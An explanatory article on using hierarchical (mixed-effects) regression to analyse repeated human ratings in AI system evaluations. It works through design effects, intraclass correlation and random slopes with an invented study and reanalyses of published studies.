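# Hierarchical Bayesian regression for repeated human ratings of AI systems

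## Why are the ratings in a human-rated AI evaluation not independent?

Hierarchical Bayesian regression is a statistical method for grouped data, such as several test results from each school, several blood readings from each patient, or several scores from each judge. It is one of a family of models also called multilevel or mixed models, which education researchers use to separate differences between pupils from differences between schools. The method is "hierarchical" because the model includes terms for the groups. It is "Bayesian" because the analyst combines the data with assumptions stated beforehand to get a probability distribution over the unknown quantity. The method suits evaluations of AI systems because the people in them nearly always contribute more than once.

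### How such an evaluation runs

Many evaluations need two groups of people. Participants talk with the systems being tested, often playing a role from a written scenario. Raters then read and score the transcripts.

*Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues, 2026) compared a Google language model with a version of the same model trained on simulated psychiatric interviews. Thirty-two psychiatrists played the patients. In each of 60 matched pairs, one psychiatrist played the same patient twice, once with each model, 48 hours apart, in random order and without knowing which model was which. A separate panel of 15 psychiatrists scored the 120 transcripts, with one rater per transcript, so that the mood of a live conversation would not affect the clinical scores. A *conversation pair* is two conversations by one participant on the same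 task, one with each system.

The 60 pairs came from 32 people, an average of nearly two each, and 15 psychiatrists rated the 120 transcripts, an average of eight each. Pairs that share a person or a psychiatrist are not independent. The trained model had the higher total score in 46 of the 60 pairs, and the researchers assessed that result with a sign test, which treats the pairs as independent, like coin tosses. The direction of the result is hardly in doubt, but the stated range (64 to 87 percent of pairs) is less secure because it assumes independence.

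Repetition is often much greater than this. In *Evaluating Gemini in an arena for learning* (2025), 189 educators produced 1,333 head-to-head match-ups between AI tutors, about seven per educator, and 206 experts gave 4,306 assessments of them, about 21 per expert. In *Clarify User Expertise* (2026), ten graduate students held 50 conversations each and scored the answers themselves. Even 500 conversations are limited evidence when only ten people scored them, because another ten might have given different scores. Statisticians call several observations from the same person or thing *repeated measures*. *LearnLM* (2024), a paper on a Google tutoring model, gives this repetition as the reason for using hierarchical regression.

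### The statistical terms

The *mean* of a set of scores is their sum divided by how many there are, so the mean of 3, 2, 1, 0 and −1 is 1. Their *variance*, the average squared distance from the mean, measures how widely they spread. Here it is (4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4) / 5 = 2. To estimate the variance of a larger population from these five scores, an analyst would divide by four instead, though this correction hardly matters when there are many scores. The *standard deviation* is the square root of the variance. When a score is the sum of several unrelated influences, its variance is the sum of their variances, a property that later sections use.

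The mean score would vary a little if the study were repeated, and the *standard error* is the typical size of that variation. For n independent scores, it equals √(variance/n), so 50 scores with a variance of 2 give √(2/50) = 0.2. Halving the standard error takes four times as many scores.

That formula assumes the ratings are independent. Two ratings are independent if, once you know the mean, knowing one doesn't help you guess the other. Suppose five people held the five opinions above and each wrote theirs down ten times. The 50 scores would have a variance of 2, and the formula would still give 0.2, even though the data contain only five opinions. Real raters don't repeat the same score every time, but each rater's scores do resemble one another, which causes a milder form of the same problem.

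A *regression* is an equation that builds each score from a few named parts and a leftover, the *residual*. In a very simple regression, a score is an average level, plus an extra amount if the conversation was with system A, plus the residual. The regression in *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026), which compares medical AI systems with primary-care doctors, has a part for the system or doctor. It also has parts for the clinical scenario and the actor who played the patient, because some cases are harder than others and some actors grade more harshly.

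Scenario and actor are *grouping factors* in that study, which are variables that sort the scores into groups whose members may resemble one another. A single set of ratings can have several. In *CPM-MultiAgent* (2026), a study of software that simulates patients' emotions, 12 nursing experts gave 360 ratings to 120 cases, with three experts rating each case. The ratings form 120 groups of three when sorted by case and 12 groups of 30 when sorted by expert. The researchers averaged the ratings of each case before computing the overall mean and spread. This removes the grouping by case but not the grouping by expert, since the 120 averages still come from the same 12 people, each of whom contributed to 30 of them.

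Groups are *nested* when each belongs to only one larger group, as each conversation belongs to the participant who held it. They are *crossed* when they combine with one another. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) worked with both arrangements in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. In one of their datasets, 123 raters all judged the safety of the same 350 conversations, so raters and conversations are fully crossed. In another, social-media comments are nested in batches of 20, and the same raters judged every comment in a batch, so raters and comments are crossed only within batches. Many evaluations are partly crossed, with each rater seeing some of the participants. Pandita and colleagues point out that earlier methods for planning such studies drew each item's ratings independently, as if no rater judged more than one item, and that this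 overstates the strength of the evidence a dataset provides.

### How ratings come to resemble one another

**Leniency.** *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) calls a rater lenient if they consistently give higher scores than others regardless of quality, and severe if they consistently give lower ones. The paper reanalyses scores from 1 to 7 that 15 raters gave to summaries of news articles, most of them machine-written. Most raters were near the middle, but three were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe.

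When the panel changes, differences in reviewers' leniency can hide a change in the AI system's performance. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied an AI agent that interviews job candidates, using 2,611 recorded interviews scored by human reviewers. One reviewer worked alone until late May, when a stricter colleague joined and the raw scores stopped rising. The two reviewers' scores differed by 0.79 standard deviations on the same batches of interviews. After adjusting for reviewers, Zhang and Esposito found that the agent had improved by 0.53 standard deviations between March and August, which was less than the difference between the two reviewers.

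Chatbot research has dealt with this problem since at least 2018, when the statistical model in *Importance of Search and Evaluation Strategies in Neural Dialogue Modeling* included a separate bias term for each annotator. More recent studies suggest that such a term is needed because a single rating carries rather little information about the conversation. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) had crowd workers judge 200 dialogues about film recommendations on 18 questions. Depending on the question, the dialogue accounted for only 12 to 30 percent of the variance in one rating, and the rest came from the rater's habits and noise. These dialogues were between two people, so the figures apply only roughly to AI systems. In *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue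 Evaluation*, Finch, Finch and Choi (2024) studied 400 conversations that 46 students had held with older chatbots. Agreement between the students' scores and those of outside readers, and between one set of outside readers and another, rarely passed 0.5 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

A rater who likes long, structured answers will favour whichever system writes them, in transcript after transcript. Having the same rater compare both systems doesn't remove this bias. In principle, it does correct for general leniency or harshness, because a rater who is one point too harsh on both systems still gets the difference between them right. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish found signs of system-specific bias, since the same rater's severity shifted from system to system, though some of those estimates rest on few ratings.

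In *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2026), four specialists scored consultations by an AI system and by human audiologists, mostly on five-point scales, without knowing which was which. The AI's average lead was 1.23 points for history-taking and clinical reasoning and 1.92 points for the item that covers written plans. If the study had asked for a single overall rating, a rater who cares most about written plans would probably have put the AI further ahead than one who cares most about history-taking. Giving each of them more transcripts would not have closed the gap, because each rater's taste would have affected every new score.

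Ratings can also resemble each other because a participant or conversation suits one system. In the same audiology study, the AI led the human audiologists by 1.75 points on the Chinese cases and by 0.91 on the English ones. The AI scored higher in Chinese than in English, while the human audiologists scored higher in English, so even a fair-minded rater with many Chinese cases would have seen a wider gap.

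Participants can tilt a comparison in a similar way. In the psychiatric study, each actor decided at each turn whether the model had asked tactfully enough to be told key facts. The trained model used a median of 60 turns per interview, and the untrained model used 8. An actor who was slow to reveal those facts would probably have given the more persistent model an advantage in every pair they played. A single conversation can also go well for one system by chance, perhaps because of a lucky early question. Everyone who reads that transcript sees the same question, so their scores rise together even though none of them influenced the others.

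### The worked example

The examples from here on use an invented study. Twenty participants each hold three pairs of conversations with two systems, A and B, which gives 60 pairs. Three of 12 raters judge each pair, and each gives it one preference score, a whole number from −3 (B much better) to +3 (A much better), with 0 for no preference. There are 180 scores in total. Each rater judges 15 pairs and never sees the same participant twice. The mean score is 0.35, a slight preference for A.

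Pairs are nested in participants. Raters and participants are partially crossed, since each rater scores conversations from 15 of the 20 participants, and each participant's conversations go to 9 of the 12 raters. Every score compares A with B directly, so a rater's general leniency cancels out and only the rater's taste still affects the score.

The scores have a total variance of 2.00, which divides into four *variance components*, one for each source of variation:

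| Source | Variance | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | 0.20 | how far a person's conversations tend to favour A or B |
| Pair | 0.30 | how far one particular pair favours A or B, beyond that person's tendency |
| Rater | 0.30 | how far a rater's taste leans to A or B |
| Residual | 1.20 | everything else, such as a rater's passing reaction to one pair |
| Total | 2.00 | |

No two scores share the residual, which is by far the largest variance component, but scores can share the other components, and this makes them dependent. Each of the 180 scores has two others for the same pair, and shares with them both the participant's tendency and the pair's own, which account for 0.50 of the total variance of 2.00. It also shares 0.20 with six scores from the same participant's other pairs and 0.30 with another 14 from the same rater. It shares nothing with the remaining 157.

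These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. In practice, the analyst has to estimate the variance components from the same 180 scores used for the comparison, and 12 raters give only limited information about how much raters in general differ.

Each score tends to resemble only 22 of the other 179, and most of the variance is residual. But the standard error formula still needs a value for n, the number of independent pieces of evidence in the ratings, and this could be taken as 180 scores, 60 pairs, 20 participants or 12 raters.

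## How much is certainty overstated when repeated ratings are counted as independent?

In the worked example, the 180 scores carry about as much information about the average preference as 43 independent scores would, which matches none of those four counts. An analyst who treats all 180 as independent gets a standard error about half as large as it should be.

### The variance of the mean

The total variance divided by the number of scores is 2.00/180 = 0.0111, and the square root of that is the standard error, 0.105. Analysts usually use the standard error to calculate a 95% *confidence interval*, a range produced by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated studies. The interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the mean, here from 0.14 to 0.56. All of it is above zero, so analysts would report that people prefer system A.

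To get the correct figure, write each score as a sum:

score = average preference + participant's tendency + pair's own lean + rater's taste + residual

The study is meant to measure the average preference. The other four terms vary around zero, with the variances given earlier. The mean of the 180 scores equals the average preference plus the average of each of these four terms. Because the terms are uncorrelated, the variance of the mean is the sum of the variances of those four averages.

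Dividing the rater variance by 180 is wrong because each rater gives 15 scores, and the same taste enters all 15. The 180 taste terms therefore average to the mean of 12 independent numbers, one per rater. Each has a variance of 0.30, so their mean has a variance of 0.30/12 = 0.0250. Only the residual is new in every score, so only its variance is divided by 180.

| Source | Variance in one score | Divided by | Variance in the mean | Share of the mean's variance |
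|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | 0.20 | 20 | 0.0100 | 21% |
| Pair | 0.30 | 60 | 0.0050 | 11% |
| Rater | 0.30 | 12 | 0.0250 | 54% |
| Residual | 1.20 | 180 | 0.0067 | 14% |
| Total | 2.00 | | 0.0467 | 100% |

The standard error is √0.0467 = 0.216, and the 95% interval runs from −0.07 to 0.77. The interval includes zero, so the same 180 scores are no longer enough to tell which system people prefer.

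Raters' tastes account for 15 percent of the variance of a single score but more than half of the variance of the mean. The share from residual noise falls from 60 percent to 14 percent, because averaging removes most of the noise but much less of the variation in raters' tastes. Since individual scores are mostly noise, someone who looked only at them might underestimate how much differences between raters matter.

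Suppose A and B were equally good. An analyst who uses a standard error of 0.105 would report a difference whenever the mean is more than 0.207 from zero. The correct standard error is 0.216, so this would happen in about 34 percent of studies instead of the intended 5 percent. Equivalently, the *coverage* of the interval labelled 95%, which is the share of repeated studies in which it contains the true value, is about 66 percent.

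Even the wider interval is slightly too narrow, because the calculation treats the four variance components as known. In practice, an analyst would have to estimate them with data from only 12 raters.

### The design effect and the intraclass correlation

The *design effect* is the true variance of an average divided by the variance it would have if all observations were independent. Here it is 0.0467/0.0111 = 4.2. The *effective sample size* is the number of scores divided by the design effect, 180/4.2, or about 43. The true standard error is about 2.05 times the one calculated by assuming independence, because it grows in proportion to the square root of the design effect.

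A design effect depends on how many scores each group has and how strongly those scores resemble one another. The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) measures this resemblance as the share of the total variance that two scores from the same group have in common. The ICC is 0.30/2.00 = 0.15 for two scores from the same rater. It is 0.50/2.00 = 0.25 for two scores for the same pair, because they share both the participant's tendency and the pair's own lean. It is 0.10 for two scores for different pairs by the same participant.

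With one grouping factor and m scores in every group, the formula is

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

The 1 stands for the score itself, and m − 1 is the number of other scores in its group. If raters were the only grouping factor in the worked example, the design effect would be 1 + 14 × 0.15 = 3.1. Even a small ICC of 0.15 has a large effect here because each score has 14 others from the same rater.

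The full design effect adds up the terms for the pair, the participant's other pairs and the rater:

1 + 2 × 0.25 + 6 × 0.10 + 14 × 0.15 = 4.2

An analysis that allows for some of these groupings and overlooks the rest leaves out part of that sum.

| Grouping the analysis allows for | Design effect | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.105 | 0.14 to 0.56 |
| Pairs only | 1.5 | 0.129 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
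| Participants and their pairs | 2.1 | 0.153 | 0.05 to 0.65 |
| Raters only | 3.1 | 0.186 | −0.01 to 0.71 |
| Participants, pairs and raters | 4.2 | 0.216 | −0.07 to 0.77 |

Averaging the three scores for each pair and treating the 60 averages as independent is roughly equivalent to allowing for pairs only. *CPM-MultiAgent* did this with its 120 cases. The precaution is common, but in the worked example it closes only about a fifth of the gap between the naive standard error and the correct one. An analyst who also allows for participants would still report a preference for A.

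When groups are large, even a small ICC can greatly reduce the effective sample size. In *Clarify User Expertise*, ten students scored 50 conversations each. If the ICC for scores from the same student were 0.05, the design effect would be 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45, and the 500 scores would carry about as much information as 145 independent scores. Having the same ten students score more conversations could never raise the effective sample size above 10/0.05 = 200, because it levels off at the number of groups divided by the ICC.

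The formula also assumes that every rater gives the same number of scores. If one rater in the worked example had judged all 60 pairs and the other 11 had shared the remaining 120 scores, the panel would have been equivalent to between six and seven raters with equal workloads, and the standard error would have risen from 0.216 to about 0.259. Crowdsourced studies can have this problem because a few workers may do much of the rating.

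Researchers often report an ICC for a different purpose, to show that raters agree. In the audiology study, Li and colleagues found an ICC of 0.57 for two raters' overall scores of the same consultation, and 0.73 for the reliability of the two raters' average. High agreement helps when the aim is to measure one consultation well, but it also means that a second rating of that consultation adds less information about the average consultation. At an ICC of 0.57, two ratings of one consultation give as much information about that average as about 1.3 ratings of separate consultations (2/1.57).

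Treating repeated ratings as independent can also make an interval too wide. Suppose each rater scores A and B separately, each score has a variance of 1.0, and a rater's two scores have a correlation of 0.6 because some raters are lenient and others harsh. The difference between the two scores has a variance of 1.0 + 1.0 − 2 × 0.6 = 0.8. Treating the scores as independent would give a variance of 2.0 and overstate the uncertainty in the difference.

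### What more ratings buy

In the worked example, collecting more ratings from the raters already hired and trained does very little to narrow the interval, even though this is the obvious remedy when an interval includes zero.

| Change to the study | Ratings | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 180 | 0.216 |
| Six ratings per pair, same 12 raters | 360 | 0.208 |
| Twice the participants and pairs, same 12 raters | 360 | 0.189 |
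| 24 raters, everything else unchanged | 180 | 0.185 |
| Twice the participants, pairs and raters | 360 | 0.153 |

Doubling the ratings per pair halves the residual's contribution from 0.0067 to 0.0033 and leaves the other three contributions unchanged. Even an unlimited number of ratings by these 12 raters on these 60 pairs would leave a standard error of 0.200. Dividing the original 180 ratings among 24 raters gives a smaller standard error than that. It also gives a slightly smaller standard error than doubling the participants, conversations and ratings together, which would cost far more.

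If the mean stays at 0.35, the interval will exclude zero only if the standard error falls below about 0.179. Thirty raters giving six scores each would be just enough. To reach that with 12 raters, the study would need more than three times as many participants, pairs and ratings. These figures depend on the invented components. If participants differed much more than raters do, the money would be better spent on adding participants. The calculation also leaves out the training that new raters need.

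In *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments in which samples of participants respond to samples of stimuli*, Westfall, Kenny and Judd (2014) worked out the general version of this limit for experiments in which a sample of people responds to a sample of pictures or words. They calculated *power*, the chance that a study detects a difference that really exists, for five common designs. When every participant sees the same stimuli, adding participants typically raises power only toward a maximum below 100 percent. The stimulus sample sets that maximum, which can be low.

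The number of raters also limits power in the worked example. If the true preference were 0.35, the study as designed would have about 37 percent power. With unlimited participants, conversations and ratings but only 12 raters, the standard error would be √0.0250 = 0.158 and power would be about 60 percent.

### From words to raters

Psychologists first met this problem in experiments on words. Suppose an experimenter tests whether people recognise nouns faster than verbs, using 50 people and 20 words of each kind. By chance, the 20 nouns may be slightly more familiar than nouns in general. Everyone sees the same words, so testing another 50 people would measure the effect of that extra familiarity more precisely without removing it.

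Statisticians treat a grouping factor as *fixed* when the groups in the study are the only ones of interest, and as *random* when those groups represent a larger population. Experimenters treated people as random and words as fixed, then drew conclusions about language in general. Coleman raised this problem in 1964, according to R-bloggers' *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, but its name comes from *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, which the psychologist Herbert Clark published in 1973.

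Clark's remedy used the F statistic, which for a simple comparison is the squared difference divided by its estimated variance. Experimenters can compute it across people (F1) and across words (F2). Clark combined them as

min F′ = (F1 × F2) / (F1 + F2)

The reciprocal of min F′ is 1/F1 + 1/F2, so the method in effect adds the variance due to people to the variance due to words. In the worked example, where raters take the place of words, the variance allowing for participants and pairs is 0.0233 and the variance allowing for raters is 0.0344. Their total, 0.0578, is somewhat above the correct 0.0467 because both figures include ordinary noise. The method is therefore cautious, which is why its name includes "min".

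Passing the two tests separately is not enough to accept a difference, because each test leaves out most of the variance that the other includes. If the mean in the worked example had been 0.38, it would have been 2.5 standard errors from zero allowing only for participants and pairs, and 2.05 allowing only for raters, both above the usual threshold of 1.96. With everything allowed for at once, it would have been only 1.76.

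Forster and Dickinson (1976), in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, used simulated experiments to measure how often the different tests find effects that don't exist. In extreme cases, the separate tests did so at least ten times as often as intended. Requiring both tests to find an effect didn't reliably hold the error rate to its intended level either.

The warnings had a limited effect. Nearly four decades after Clark's paper, Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012) called the problem "pervasive but largely ignored" in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*. In one of their examples, researchers measure implicit attitudes by showing participants photographs of particular Black and white people. The photographs are a sample of those the researchers could have used, but the analysis seldom accounts for this. They propose fitting one model with random effects for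 both participants and stimuli. In a paper on the same kind of measure, Wolsiefer explains that without these random effects, the results extend to new participants only if they see exactly the same stimuli, and a statistically significant finding may disappear when another laboratory chooses comparable pictures.

The 2018 thesis *Power and Type-1 Error Trade-Off in ANOVA versus Linear Mixed-Effects Models* simulated experiments based on a real dataset from a task in which people react to pictures or words. When the analysis ignored variation between stimuli, it found a significant effect in up to 58 percent of the simulated experiments that had no real effect. Suitable mixed models brought the rate back to about 5 percent. By the arithmetic used for the worked example, a rate of 58 percent corresponds to a design effect of between 12 and 13, so the invented study in that example is far from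 the worst case.

The grouping factor can be people as well as words or pictures. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2016) includes studies of patients and therapists, both of which are samples of people. An AI evaluation with participants and raters has the same structure. Whether raters should count as random depends on the claim. A company can treat its four reviewers as fixed if it only wants to know what those four prefer, but a paper about what clinicians in general prefer has to treat its raters as random.

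### Four raters and 115 comparisons

The audiology study shows how much apparent certainty can depend on how the evidence is counted. For each of 58 simulated cases, two of the four raters scored the AI's consultation and two scored the human audiologist's. The same rater scored both consultations for a case in 115 instances. The AI scored higher in 107 of these comparisons, lower in five and the same in three. Li and colleagues applied a one-sided sign test, which assumes that the comparisons are independent, and reported a p-value below 10⁻²⁰. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this favourable to the AI if neither side had an advantage.

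But those 115 comparisons came from four people, who each contributed between 26 and 31. All four gave the AI the higher average score. If each rater were equally likely to lean either way, all four would favour the AI with probability (1/2)^4 = 1/16, or 0.0625. This is the smallest p-value a sign test on four raters can give, so the test can't reach the customary 0.05 however large the AI's lead. The two p-values describe the same ratings but differ by more than 18 orders of magnitude.

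The figure of 1/16 is too pessimistic as a summary, because it discards the size of each rater's preference. The published results allow a better calculation:

| Rater | Cases compared | AI's average lead (points) | AI scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 28 | 1.19 | 25 |
| R2 | 30 | 0.64 | 25 |
| R3 | 26 | 2.34 | 26 |
| R4 | 31 | 1.38 | 31 |

The four leads average 1.39 points, with a standard deviation of 0.71. Treating them as four independent observations gives a standard error of 0.71/√4, or about 0.35. Because four numbers give a poor estimate of the standard deviation, the 95% interval extends 3.18 standard errors to either side instead of 1.96, from about 0.3 to 2.5 points. The study's main interval, which treats the 58 cases as independent, runs from 1.15 to 1.54. Both intervals exclude zero, so both support an advantage for the AI, but the size of that advantage is much less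 certain than the main interval implies.

Li and colleagues published the rater-level figures needed for this calculation. They also recalculated the result with each rater left out in turn, and the AI's lead stayed between 1.10 and 1.60 points. This is good evidence that no single rater produced the result, but weaker evidence about how a fifth rater would judge, because each recalculation still treats the 58 cases as the independent units and uses three of the same four raters. The researchers caution that other groups of raters might give different results.

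Seventeen audiologists held the 58 human consultations, an average of more than three each, so audiologists recur in the study just as raters do. A weak audiologist would have widened the AI's lead in several cases at once, and neither the case-level nor the rater-level interval directly accounts for this.

The design also makes it hard to say why the raters differ. R3, whose scores gave the AI by far the largest lead, rated only Chinese consultations, while the other three raters worked in both languages. Without R3, the AI's lead on Chinese cases falls from 1.75 points to about 1.3, against 0.91 on English cases. R3 may therefore account for much of the apparent difference between languages, and some of the apparent difference between raters may come from the language of the cases. Li and colleagues add that the audiologists worked only on cases in their own working language, so the AI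 was compared with different audiologists in Chinese and in English.

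## How does the hierarchical model represent participants, raters and conversations?

A hierarchical model's regression equation is the same sum used to derive the standard error of 0.216. Fitting the model to the 180 scores estimates the four variances and the average preference together.

### The model for preference scores

Number the participants i, each participant's conversation pairs j, and the raters k. The score that rater k gives to pair j of participant i is

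yᵢⱼₖ = β + pᵢ + tᵢⱼ + rₖ + eᵢⱼₖ

| Symbol | Meaning | How many | Variance in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| β | the overall preference for A, which the study is meant to measure | 1 | none, a single fixed number |
| pᵢ | how far participant i's conversations tend to favour A or B, relative to β | 20 | σₚ² = 0.20 |
| tᵢⱼ | how far this pair favours A or B, beyond the participant's tendency | 60 | σₜ² = 0.30 |
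| rₖ | how far rater k's taste leans to A or B | 12 | σᵣ² = 0.30 |
| eᵢⱼₖ | the residual, new in every score | 180 | σₑ² = 1.20 |

The subscripts show which groups are nested and which are crossed. The pair effect is indexed by both participant and pair, because participant 5's second pair is unrelated to participant 6's second pair. The rater effect is indexed only by rater, because a rater brings the same taste to every participant. If the data file labels everyone's pairs 1, 2 and 3, and the analyst doesn't tell the software that the labels restart with each participant, the software will fit three pair effects instead of 60.

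Suppose rater 7 gives a score of +2 to the second pair of participant 5. One possible breakdown is

2 = 0.35 + 0.40 − 0.30 + 0.60 + 0.95

Here the participant's conversations tend to favour A, this pair went a little worse for A than is usual for that participant, the rater likes A's style, and 0.95 is left over. Nobody observes these parts separately, but the model can estimate them because they recur in different combinations. Rater 7's taste also affects 14 scores for other participants, and participant 5's tendency affects eight scores by other raters. If each participant had a single rater who judged nobody else, no analysis could separate the participant's tendency from the rater's taste.

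The model also needs a distribution for each kind of effect:

pᵢ ~ Normal(0, σₚ²), tᵢⱼ ~ Normal(0, σₜ²), rₖ ~ Normal(0, σᵣ²), eᵢⱼₖ ~ Normal(0, σₑ²)

Here ~ means "is drawn from", and Normal(0, σ²) is the bell curve with mean zero and variance σ². The mean is zero because any tendency that all raters share is already part of β. About two-thirds of the values lie within one standard deviation of zero, and about 95 percent within two. For raters' tastes, the standard deviation is √0.30, or about 0.55.

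These distributions make the model hierarchical because the scores depend on the effects, and the effects depend on the variances. An ordinary regression could also give each of the 12 raters an adjustment, but it would treat the raters as fixed because it assumes no distribution for the adjustments. The standard error would then be 0.147 and would apply only to these 12 raters. Assuming a distribution allows the model to draw conclusions about raters who were not in the study.

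The estimated spreads can be findings in themselves. If β is 0.35 and raters' tastes have a standard deviation of 0.55, about 26 percent of raters would lean towards B on average even though A is ahead overall, which a developer choosing between the two systems would probably want to know.

The "how many" column, excluding the residuals, adds up to 92 participant, pair and rater effects, but the model has only five quantities at its top level (β and four variances), so it is unclear which number measures the model's size. Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008) raise the same question in *Mixed-effects modeling with crossed random effects for subjects and items*, using an example with 1,000 people and 10,000 words, where the analyst adds either two variances or 11,000 effects. They consider counting only the variances too simple. But each effect is also less than a full parameter, because the shared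 distribution pulls the individual estimates towards zero, as the next section explains.

A paper by Baayen and colleagues introduced many psychologists to models with crossed effects. Textbooks of the time mostly covered nested groups, and experimenters generally still tested people and words separately. Baayen and colleagues showed how to fit both in one model with free software that Bates had developed. They also simulated 1,000 experiments with 20 people, 40 words and no real effect, in which each word appeared in only one of the two conditions. An analysis that allowed for differences between people but not between words found a significant effect in 23.8 percent of the experiments, compared with 5.5 percent for the crossed model. With only eight people and eight words, the crossed model's rate rose to 8.8 percent with an ordinary t-test, so including the right terms does not fully make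 up for having few groups.

### Separate scores for A and B

Many evaluations have no direct preference score. Raters score each conversation separately, say from 1 to 7, and the analyst compares the systems afterwards. The model then has to describe the general level of the scores as well as the difference between systems. Let x be +½ when the score is for A and −½ when it is for B. Then

score = α + Pᵢ + Tᵢⱼ + Rₖ + (β + pᵢ + tᵢⱼ + rₖ) × x + u

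The new symbol α is the average score across both systems, and u is the residual of a single score. The capital letters are *random intercepts*, which are deviations in the overall level. Rₖ is rater k's leniency, Pᵢ is how high participant i's conversations score with either system, and Tᵢⱼ is the corresponding deviation for one pair. The small letters are *random slopes*, which are deviations in the difference between systems. They mean the same as in the model for preference scores.

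Baayen and colleagues illustrate the distinction with an invented reaction-time experiment. People take 522 milliseconds on average under one condition and 19 milliseconds less under the other. One person is generally 26 milliseconds faster than average, and that difference is an intercept. The change of condition speeds that person up by 8 milliseconds instead of 19, and the 11-millisecond difference is a slope.

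When the same rater scores both conversations in a pair, subtracting B's score from A's gives

difference = β + pᵢ + tᵢⱼ + rₖ + (u for A − u for B)

The subtraction cancels every term with a capital letter, including the rater's leniency. The rater's taste, rₖ, remains. If it favours A by half a point, it adds half a point to the difference in every pair that rater judges. The model for separate scores has now become the model for preference scores. If each single score has a residual variance of 0.60, the difference has a residual variance of 1.20, and the standard error is again 0.216.

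Leniency cancels only when the same raters score both systems. Suppose six raters had scored only A and the other six only B, and leniency had a variance of 0.50. Each system's average would then include the average leniency of its own six raters. This would add 0.50/6 + 0.50/6 = 0.167 to the variance of the difference, more than three times the total variance of 0.0467 in the original design. The analyst also couldn't estimate how raters' tastes differ, since no rater would have judged both systems.

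Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013) give a general rule for choosing random effects in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*. If a person or item appears in only one condition, a random intercept is enough. If the person or item appears in both, with several observations in each, the model also needs a random slope. For the same reason, the worked example has no term for a rater's special liking for a particular pair. Each rater scores a pair only once, so such a liking is part of the residual.

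A model with only random intercepts for participants and raters captures differences that cancel out when AI systems are compared, but has no term for the differences that remain. This shortcut is tempting because the published description can still truthfully call it a mixed-effects model with random effects for participants and raters, and the output will show sizeable variances for both.

In the worked example, the slopes for participant, pair and rater have variances of 0.20, 0.30 and 0.30, or 0.80 in total. Each slope moves A's score by half its value in one direction and B's score by half in the other, so together they add 0.80/4 = 0.20 to the variance of a single score. A model without slopes counts this variance as residual noise, which raises the residual variance from 0.60 to about 0.80. It treats that noise as independent across scores and averages it over 180 scores for each system,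 giving a standard error just under 0.10. This is less than half the correct value, and slightly further from it than the 0.105 from ignoring the groups altogether. If A and B were equally good, an analyst using this model would report a difference in nearly 40 percent of studies.

The same question arises when a study compares stages of a conversation. Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, had 43 clinicians and trainees write messages from fictional clients to a language model and then judge its replies. They collected 829 judged replies and found that the model became less likely to invite further discussion as the client disclosed more risk factors. Their regression has random effects for clinicians and for the statements the clinicians paraphrased. The clinician effect accounts for some participants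 being more inclined than others to judge that a reply invites further discussion. The researchers expected each participant's inclination to stay constant across their judgements.

A random intercept assumes that each clinician is stricter or more lenient by the same amount in every conversation. If some clinicians grew stricter as the conversation became more alarming, the effect of conversation length would differ between clinicians, and the model would need a separate slope for each clinician. The researchers argue that their estimates should be sound even if they were wrong to leave out interactions between a clinician and a particular text. This may well be true of the estimated trend, but its standard error could still be too small.

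### What leaving out a term costs

When an analyst leaves a term out of the model, the remaining terms absorb its variance, and the effect on the standard error depends on which ones do. The figures below are for the preference scores. The last column gives the share of studies that would report a difference at the usual 5 percent threshold if A and B were equally good.

| Term left out | Where its variance goes | Standard error | False positives |
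|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.216 | 5% |
| Pair | 0.075 to participant, 0.225 to residual | 0.216 | 5% |
| Participant | 0.20 to pair | 0.200 | 7% |
| Rater | 0.30 to residual | 0.153 | 17% |
| All three | 0.80 to residual | 0.105 | 34% |

Raters and pairs have the same variance, 0.30, but leaving out the rater term does far more harm than leaving out the pair term. Without the rater term, variation in raters' tastes becomes part of the residual, so it appears to add 0.0017 to the variance of the mean instead of 0.0250.

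The pair term can be left out because pairs are nested in participants. Each participant's average includes the average of that person's three pair effects, so participants' averages vary more when pairs do. A model without a pair term attributes this extra variation to the participants. The participant variance rises from 0.20 to 0.275 and the residual variance from 1.20 to 1.425. Together, these two sources contribute 0.275/20 + 1.425/180 = 0.0217 to the variance of the mean, the same as participants, pairs and residual contribute in the full model.

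Leaving out the participant term is riskier. The pair term absorbs the variance between participants, but the model then treats the 60 pairs as independent even though they come from 20 people. The effect on the standard error is small here because participants vary little. If the participant variance were 0.60 instead of 0.20, the correct standard error would be 0.258, but the model without the participant term would give 0.216.

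Omitting a crossed factor is generally harmful, while omitting the lower of two nested factors is often harmless for the overall mean. The lower factor does matter for comparisons made at its own level. Suppose each participant did a different task in each of their three pairs, every rater judged each task equally often, and the analyst wanted to know whether the preference for A was stronger on one task than on another. Variation between pairs would add uncertainty to that comparison. Without a pair term, the standard error of the difference between two tasks would be about 0.22, when it should be about 0.26.

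Baayen and colleagues also found in simulations that variance from an omitted term moves into the residual. They generated data with standard deviations of 40 for words, 80 for people and 50 for the residual. The full model estimated these as 39, 77 and 50. Without a term for words, the estimated residual rose to 62, while the estimate for people hardly changed. An analyst who saw only the second model would think the data were rather noisy and would not notice that a term was missing.

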